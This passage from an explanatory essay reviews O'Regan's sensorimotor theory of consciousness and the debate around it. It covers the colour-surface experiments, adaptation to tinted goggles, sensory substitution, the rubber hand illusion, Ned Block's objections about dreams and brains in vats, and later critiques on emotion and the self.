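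Philipona and O'Regan compared these peaks with the World Color Survey, in which speakers from 110 non-industrial societies chose the best examples of their own colour words from the same chips and ten greys. The chips chosen most often lay close to the peaks, as did the hues people judge to be pure, such as a red with no trace of yellow or blue. The pair judged the match with the survey by eye. Witzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64, which means the index accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in how often people chose a chip.

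Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, objected that the empirical meaning of the mathematics was unclear, that the index was faulty and that the comparison with the survey lacked numbers it needed. Philipona and O'Regan, in *Reply to Johnson and Wright*, answered that their critics had misunderstood the paper's purpose and some elementary mathematics. The correlation from the 2015 study supplies some of the missing numbers, but the study also found a more serious problem.

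Witzel and colleagues varied the lights, the sensors and the colour chips one at a time. The index still matched people's choices under fluorescent lamps and randomly generated lights, and even with sensors quite unlike human cones. But when they replaced the strongly coloured chips with chips of roughly equal, moderate saturation, the index accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in people's choices. The strongest Munsell colours cluster around red, yellow, green and blue, and people tend to choose strong colours as their best examples. So the original match may partly reflect which paints the chip makers could produce.

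Comparing the dull chips with choices among bright ones isn't quite fair to the model, because nobody picks a dull red as the best red. But the peaks for the duller chips also missed the pure hues, where this objection doesn't apply because a dull red can be as free of yellow and blue as a bright one. However, Philipona and O'Regan had found peaks near the pure hues when they compared surfaces by a different, purely physical measure of how strong a colour is. Witzel and colleagues leave open which property of the surfaces produces the match.

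Even a perfect match would not explain how red feels or why it doesn't look green, because the index gives red, green and blue high scores for the same reason. Witzel and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how these properties of surfaces become perception. They also created artificial surfaces that would produce the same cone responses as the Munsell chips in white light but had quite different scores. If the look of red consisted in the law that the index measures, it is hard to see why a chip and its artificial match should look the same at a glance. O'Regan would presumably say that the brain recognises the usual law of red from a single sample, but then the brain's recognition would determine the look, not the surface's actual behaviour.

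The calculation also involves action only indirectly, because in it the lighting varies and nobody moves. Witzel and colleagues connect it with action by pointing out that daylight changes slowly, so most fast changes happen when people tilt things or carry them from shade into sun. A supporter of the brain view could accept all of this and say that the brain has adapted to the surfaces around us. In the debate with Block, O'Regan calls the work "only a very first step", though a surprisingly successful one.

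### Glasses with a blue half and a yellow half

If the laws of colour determine how colours look, then people should come to see colours differently when those laws change. Ivo Kohler had people wear goggles that tinted, for example, one side of the view yellow and the other side blue. The goggles stay still on the head while the eyes move behind them, so the same spot on the retina receives yellowish light when the wearer looks one way and bluish light when the wearer looks the other. Within days, the wearers saw colours as normal again. Simple tiring of the cones can't explain this, because it couldn't cancel both tints at once.

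O'Regan and colleagues say their approach predicts this adaptation. The wearers have learnt a new law, in which a shift from yellow to blue accompanies an eye movement and gives no information about the objects. Celeste McCollough (1965) and others criticised Kohler's experiments, so O'Regan and Aline Bompas ran new tests with half-tinted spectacles. They concluded that people can adapt in this way. The 2005 chapter doesn't report how large the effect was or how many people showed it.

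A theory that places experience in the brain predicts the same result. The brain has some information about where the eyes are pointing and could use it to subtract the tint. Colours would then look normal again because activity in the colour areas had changed. The result would favour O'Regan only if colours looked normal again without a change in that activity, and asking wearers what they see can't show this.

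### Seeing with the skin and feeling with a rubber hand

In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device for blind people that turned the picture from a video camera into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. A later version stimulates the tongue through a 12-by-12 grid, and other devices turn pictures into sound. O'Regan's approach predicts that people can see through such a device to the extent that its signals follow the laws of vision. Some users say they see. O'Regan and colleagues cite Pat Fletcher, a blind woman who said at a 2002 conference that she could see through a device that feeds her sounds.

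Such a statement is hard to interpret, because "seeing" might mean having a visual experience, or it might mean finding out where things are without touching them, which a blind person could reasonably call seeing even if it felt like hearing. A more telling prediction is that the closer a device comes to the laws of vision, the more visual it should feel. In 2005 the co-authors noted that nobody had yet systematically analysed which laws the existing devices reproduce, so users' reports could not test this prediction.

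Sensory substitution is evidence against the old idea that each nerve produces its own kind of sensation whatever stimulates it. It is much weaker evidence against a modern brain theory, which would predict a visual experience if sounds from the device came to activate a user's visual areas. O'Regan also expects the cortex to change, but in the debate with Block he calls the changes a consequence of the brain having learned the new laws, not the cause of the new experience. He says the same of ferrets that see with their auditory cortex after researchers have rerouted the nerves from their eyes. The ferrets are a problem for the view that a feel depends on which patch of cortex is active, but someone who thinks it depends on how the cortex is active can say that the auditory cortex has learned from the rerouted input to work like a visual one.

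Touch can also seem to occur outside the body. O'Regan's everyday example is a driver who feels the kerb against the wheels while parking. In an experiment by Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen (1998), a person's arm lay hidden behind a screen, with a rubber arm in view on the table. The experimenter brushed both arms at the same time. After a few minutes, the rubber arm seemed to be the person's own, and they felt the touch there.

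O'Regan counts this rubber hand illusion among the obvious consequences of his approach. It does suggest that nerves from the hand don't by themselves determine where we feel a touch. But the person in the experiment sits still and picks up a link between a stroke they see and a stroke they feel, whereas a sensorimotor law is supposed to link input with action. A brain that works out where its body is by combining sight and touch would produce the same illusion without the person doing anything.

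## How did reviewers and philosophers answer the book?

Reviewers were friendly to the book and didn't challenge its argument much. Lubiszewski's *Book Review* (2011), which came out in Polish and was reprinted in English by AVANT in 2012, mostly summarises the chapters. He thinks even beginners could follow most of the examples, and he likes that readers can try many of the experiments at home. He notes how radical O'Regan's view is and calls the closing pages a daring declaration of faith in the theory, but he doesn't say whether he shares it. The journal Perception also reviewed the book, and booksellers' pages for O'Regan quote one sentence of its review, which praises "a strong alternative to deterministic perspectives on perception". "Deterministic" is an odd word for the theories O'Regan opposes, since his complaint is that they look for experience inside the brain.

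The serious opposition came from Ned Block and began ten years before the book. In *Behaviorism Revisited*, a comment on O'Regan and Noë's 2001 paper, Block accused them of reviving a form of behaviourism, the doctrine that two creatures have the same mental states if they respond in the same ways to the same inputs. He read their paper as claiming that two systems have the same experience if and only if they follow the same sensorimotor laws.

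Block objected to the first claim by imagining someone who can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark and can move little more than her eyelids. So few sensorimotor laws apply to her that a programmer could put them all into an ordinary laptop, yet surely she still sees something and the laptop doesn't. (Block suggests putting half a ping-pong ball over each eye to get an idea of what she sees.) By 2011 O'Regan could partly answer this, because he now required the upper tier of access for conscious experience, and the laptop lacks that access. But he also thinks that a distracted driver can experience red without being conscious of it, and it isn't obvious why the laptop couldn't do the same.

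When the two men debated the book in 2012, Block turned to the second claim.

### Which laws?

After O'Regan's opening summary, each man has six turns. Block starts by asking which laws determine the quality of an experience, since a great many apply whenever we look at anything. O'Regan can't choose the ones that go with conscious seeing, because he would be using experience to pick out the laws that are supposed to explain it.

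One of Block's examples is an afterimage. If you stare at a red rectangle for a minute and then look at a sheet of white paper, you see a green rectangle on it. The green rectangle looks bigger when you move the paper away and smaller when you bring it closer, an effect psychologists call Emmert's law. Block thinks this surprises most people because something like the opposite happens with real objects. Dreams are even less regular. When Block turns his head in a dream, he is as likely to find a different object as another side of the same one. Yet dreams and vivid mental images can be very like ordinary seeing, and Block doubts that shared laws could explain the likeness.

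Block also cites an experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy, who placed five rectangular blocks at angles between 5 and 70 degrees from people's line of sight. As people reached for a block, a device measured the gap between thumb and forefinger. Their grip was about as accurate at 70 degrees as at 5. Conscious discrimination is roughly ten times worse at 70 degrees, where people can barely see an object. So the laws that guide the hand stay much the same across the visual field, while the look of things gets far poorer. Block infers that these laws don't help to determine how things look, and he sees no way to exclude them without appealing to conscious vision.

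O'Regan answers that he doesn't exclude them. He counts any law the brain is tuned to, by which he means that the law affects how the person behaves.

This works well for afterimages. A red afterimage excites the cones much as a red surface does, and it moves with the eyes like a red object you are following. But it also swells when you look into the distance, fades, and stays when you shut your eyes. It does look like a very peculiar red object, as O'Regan's rule predicts.

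O'Regan's answer about the blocks is less convincing. He says that being able to grip things accurately, or to manage kerbs and puddles as you walk without looking down, is part of what it is like to see them out of the corner of your eye. He may be right, but your pupils also shrink in sunlight, and nobody would call that part of how sunlight looks. If he leaves the pupils out because nobody feels them shrink, he is doing what Block accused him of. He could instead leave them out because they play no part in what a person chooses to do, but then he may also have to leave out the fine adjustment of the grip, which people don't choose either.

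Block also argues that the laws of conscious and unconscious perception can differ. He describes a study by de Gardelle and colleagues, who morphed one person's face into another's and showed people faces from along the series, some of which they saw consciously and some unconsciously. The results suggested that the brain codes faces on a continuous scale when people aren't conscious of them and sorts them into categories when they are. O'Regan replies that the difference lies in the mode of access, not in the sensory quality. He needs this reply to keep quality separate from consciousness, but he gives no reason to think that the quality stays the same when the coding changes.

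### Red in a dream

Block then challenges O'Regan to name one sensorimotor law that applies whether someone is seeing, imagining or dreaming of red, but doesn't apply when the colour is green. He repeats this challenge for the rest of the debate.

O'Regan replies that vivid imagery is like normal seeing because the brain becomes active in much the same way. Block responds "OF COURSE!", since he thinks experience depends on brain activity, for colour probably in the visual areas V4 and V8. He can't see how a sensorimotor theorist is entitled to the same answer. O'Regan answers that when the brain activity that normally enables a person to interact with red things occurs with no red things present, the person has the impression of interacting with them.

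Block sees this as an either-or answer. Experiencing red would mean either following a certain law or, when the law doesn't apply, being in the brain state that usually goes with it. He objects with a comparison to water. If someone defined water by taps and rain, they could account for water on a planet with neither only by adding its physical make-up as an alternative, and then the make-up alone would be enough.

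O'Regan says that the quality always comes from the law that the brain registers as applying, and he denies that his answer is an either-or. The law of softness does apply when you squeeze a sponge, but if you imagine squeezing one vividly enough, your brain registers the same law even though it doesn't apply. He says this can happen only if you have already learnt the law.

Block asks what "registering" a law amounts to, and he rejects two possible answers:

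- *It is a kind of thought or expectation.* Anyone who thinks about a law has to think of it in some way. If the way involves no experience, a creature from outer space could think of our laws without feeling anything. If it does involve experience, for example because the person thinks in images, O'Regan has assumed what he set out to explain.
- *It is a capacity to act.* Block has the capacity to squeeze a sponge at this moment, but he isn't feeling anything soft. O'Regan would need a temporary tendency that is present whenever someone sees, imagines or dreams of red, and Block says that no sensorimotor theorist has ever specified one.

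O'Regan denies holding either view. He says the visitor from space could know every law of red, but its brain couldn't be tuned to them because it has different sense organs and muscles. If a device gave it something close to our laws, it might begin to have experiences like ours. He also denies ever offering an activity theory, since he thinks action matters only because it helps define the laws.

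Block came to think that "tuned" is just a metaphor. O'Regan's reply is the clearest statement of the theory in the debate. He says that when he squeezes a sponge, his brain detects a familiar relation between output and input. This doesn't require thought or even movement, since his brain can still be tuned to that relation after his fingers have pressed as far as they will go and stopped. The reply seems to answer Block's objection, because many simple devices detect patterns without thinking.

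It doesn't answer the challenge about red, though. The laws in O'Regan's chapter on colour concern light and movement, and Block doubts that a mental image has to involve either. He asks the reader to picture a capital D, turn it 90 degrees anticlockwise and set it on top of a J. Most people see an umbrella. Block then asks where the light was coming from and what would have happened to the umbrella if you had moved your head. He says his own image was too abstract for such questions.

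O'Regan can deal with the umbrella, because he had already said that weak imagery is more like thinking and has no sensory presence. A vivid dream of a red coat is harder for him to explain. He has to say that the sleeping brain wrongly registers the laws of red surfaces, and he offers no evidence that it does. Block has some evidence for his view. He says that activity in the early visual areas differs between seeing and imagining, while the areas he associates with conscious experience are active in both. He also says that some patients who have lost the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, still have intense visual hallucinations. This evidence doesn't rule out that the shared activity is tuned to a law, but Block can at least say roughly where to look for what the cases have in common, while O'Regan never specifies the law.

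### The brain in a vat

In his next-to-last turn, O'Regan explains how someone could feel the softness of a sponge that isn't there. The brain might be tricked into detecting the law, as in hallucinations or when a surgeon stimulates the brain. Or the person might wrongly believe they have access to such a law, as may happen in dreams, when we are less critical about what we believe.

Block says he finds this helpful, and infers that a bodiless brain in a vat would have his experiences if its activity were the same as his own at this moment. Alva Noë had tried to avoid this result by saying that the computer feeding signals to such a brain would in effect be its body. Block replies that the same signals could occur by chance, without a computer. This is wildly unlikely, but he thinks such cases show what a theory implies. If O'Regan accepts this one, he accepts that a brain state is enough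 for an experience of red, even in a brain that never belonged to a body. Noë, Susan Hurley and Evan Thompson, who are usually classed with O'Regan as sensorimotor theorists, firmly reject this.

O'Regan accepts that a brain accidentally in the same state as that of a person experiencing red would be experiencing red too, provided that the vat gives a perfect illusion of a physical environment and the brain has fully encoded the person's past, including their past encounters with red things. But he still denies that the brain state *is* the experience. He identifies the experience with the interaction that the brain state usually enables. He calls vats, hallucinations and dreams "pathological cases" in which a person mistakes the situation for a real interaction.

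The agreement weakens his position considerably. One turn earlier he had said of the sponge that "the experiencing itself lies in the actual doing of the squishing", but a brain in a vat doesn't squish anything. The agreement also undermines his comparison with skiing. Skiing needs a slope, so a brain in a vat can only seem to itself to be skiing, however perfect the illusion. If experiencing red were an activity in the same sense, the brain would only seem to itself to be experiencing red, and it is hard to see how that differs from experiencing it. "Pathological" is also a strange word for something that happens to most people when they sleep.

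Even past interaction turns out to be unnecessary. O'Regan had said that a person must have learnt the law of softness before imagining softness, but a brain that came together by chance would have learnt nothing. It would contain a record of red tomatoes and red buses that it had never met, which O'Regan's second condition seems to allow. What would make its state one of being tuned to red? The natural answer, that it would handle red things correctly if connected to eyes and hands, appeals to a disposition, and O'Regan has just told Block that the theory isn't directly about dispositions.

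O'Regan can keep a more modest theory. A state of the brain might be enough for an experience of red, while the laws of red surfaces explain why that state goes with red and not with green. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had suggested something similar in their commentary on O'Regan and Noë's 2001 paper (quoted by Bishop and Martin in *Contemporary Sensorimotor Theory*). Clark and Toribio described a robot that plays table tennis, learns its own sensorimotor laws and uses them to win. They found it implausible that such a robot sees anything as we do, but thought one could still accept the paper's proposal as an account of how visual experiences get their particular contents. O'Regan and Noë replied that the robot was far too simple to count.

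The vat case doesn't threaten an account of that kind. The work on colour and sensory substitution could continue as before, since it concerns how brains and bodies deal with a real world. But O'Regan can no longer say without qualification that experience consists in dealing with that world. Block doesn't claim to have explained experience himself. He compares us with ancient Greek philosophers who hear that matter is energy but lack the concepts to understand it. He would look for the missing concepts in neuroscience, but he calls this a bet.

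### Critics who wanted more body and more feeling

In September 2012, six months after the debate appeared, a workshop at Goldsmiths in London assessed sensorimotor theories. Bishop and Martin turned it into a book two years later. They admire the theory and write that it goes a long way towards answering at least some of the hard problems of consciousness. Two of their contributors are also sympathetic but think O'Regan has left something out.

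Paine (2014), in *Heideggerian Credentials?*, compares O'Regan with Hubert Dreyfus, who used Martin Heidegger's philosophy to criticise traditional artificial intelligence. Heidegger held that we first meet things through what they are for, so that a chair is something to sit on before it is an object with a shape. Paine finds the same idea in O'Regan's description of feeling at home on his sofa, a feeling he explains by the things he could do from there, such as fetching a coffee or going to lie down. She thinks O'Regan is closer to Heidegger than Dreyfus is. Dreyfus says that the "I" disappears when we are absorbed in what we are doing, whereas O'Regan makes a self essential to consciousness.

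Paine objects to O'Regan's account of what this self is made of. In the book he treats emotions as one more group of experiences to rate on his scales. He thinks fear seizes our attention only after we have interpreted the situation, so it is less like a sensation than a loud noise is. Paine thinks this gets the order wrong. O'Regan himself says that we notice what interests us and miss much of the rest, and she argues that nobody can be interested in something without caring about it, so the self must be able to care before it can choose what to attend to. She cites the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux for evidence that fear can occur without any cognitive input.

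The point matters most for the robots at the end of O'Regan's book. He imagines a chess machine that could stop playing and talk about the weather instead, and Paine asks where such a choice would come from. A machine with no preferences would have no reason to change the subject, so Paine is right that O'Regan's robot needs motives. It is harder to show that the robot must feel them, because a robot vacuum cleaner already "prefers" its charging station to the carpet when its battery is low, and few people think it has moods.

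In *How enactive is the dynamic sensorimotor account of raw feel?*, Scarinzi (2014) asks whether O'Regan counts as an enactivist, a question O'Regan himself raises in a footnote. Enactivists hold that a living creature and its world shape each other, so that the creature helps to bring about the world it perceives. Scarinzi concludes that O'Regan is only "semi-enactive". Like enactivists, O'Regan rejects inner copies of the world, but he describes perceiving as using movement to extract information that is already out there. This places him nearer to the psychologist James Gibson, who thought that the environment contains all the information perception needs.

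That description is fair, but it is a criticism only if you think O'Regan ought to be an enactivist. Scarinzi's more fundamental complaint is that he measures the interaction from outside and neglects the person having the experience. Her example is also fear. By O'Regan's account, moving your body changes your fear only if it gets you out of danger, so bodiliness contributes little to the feeling. Scarinzi follows Giovanna Colombetti, for whom the aroused body is itself part of how we judge a situation. On this view, when someone is waiting for a job interview, their pounding heart is part of what makes the interview alarming, not something they notice after deciding that it is. Scarinzi therefore wants researchers to combine physical measurements with people's careful reports of their experience.

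Paine praises O'Regan for including a self, while Scarinzi says he has forgotten the subject, but they are talking about different things. O'Regan's self is a set of abilities, such as knowing that one is playing chess and that one's opponent wants to win. Scarinzi uses "subject" to mean the body as a person feels it from within. O'Regan could reply that feeling something from within is what needs explaining, so it can't be part of the explanation. That would be a reasonable defence of his method, but it doesn't help him with the problem of the pounding heart.

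In his 2023 paper, O'Regan says more about emotions. He distinguishes basic ones such as fear and anger from secondary ones such as shame and guilt. He says anger, sadness and shame affect us both in the body and "as a person", whereas feeling hopeful or ridiculous seems purely mental. He explains such differences with the scheme of control he applies to perception. He also discusses hunger, thirst and pain, which some researchers call homeostatic emotions because they reflect the body's basic needs. His account of hunger puts motivation before feeling, which is close to what Paine wanted, although she wanted it to explain the self rather than hunger.

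He also discusses the fact that an experience always belongs to someone. He thinks it reasonable to hope that the cognitive, attentional and social functions of the self will explain this, and he doesn't include Scarinzi's felt body among them.
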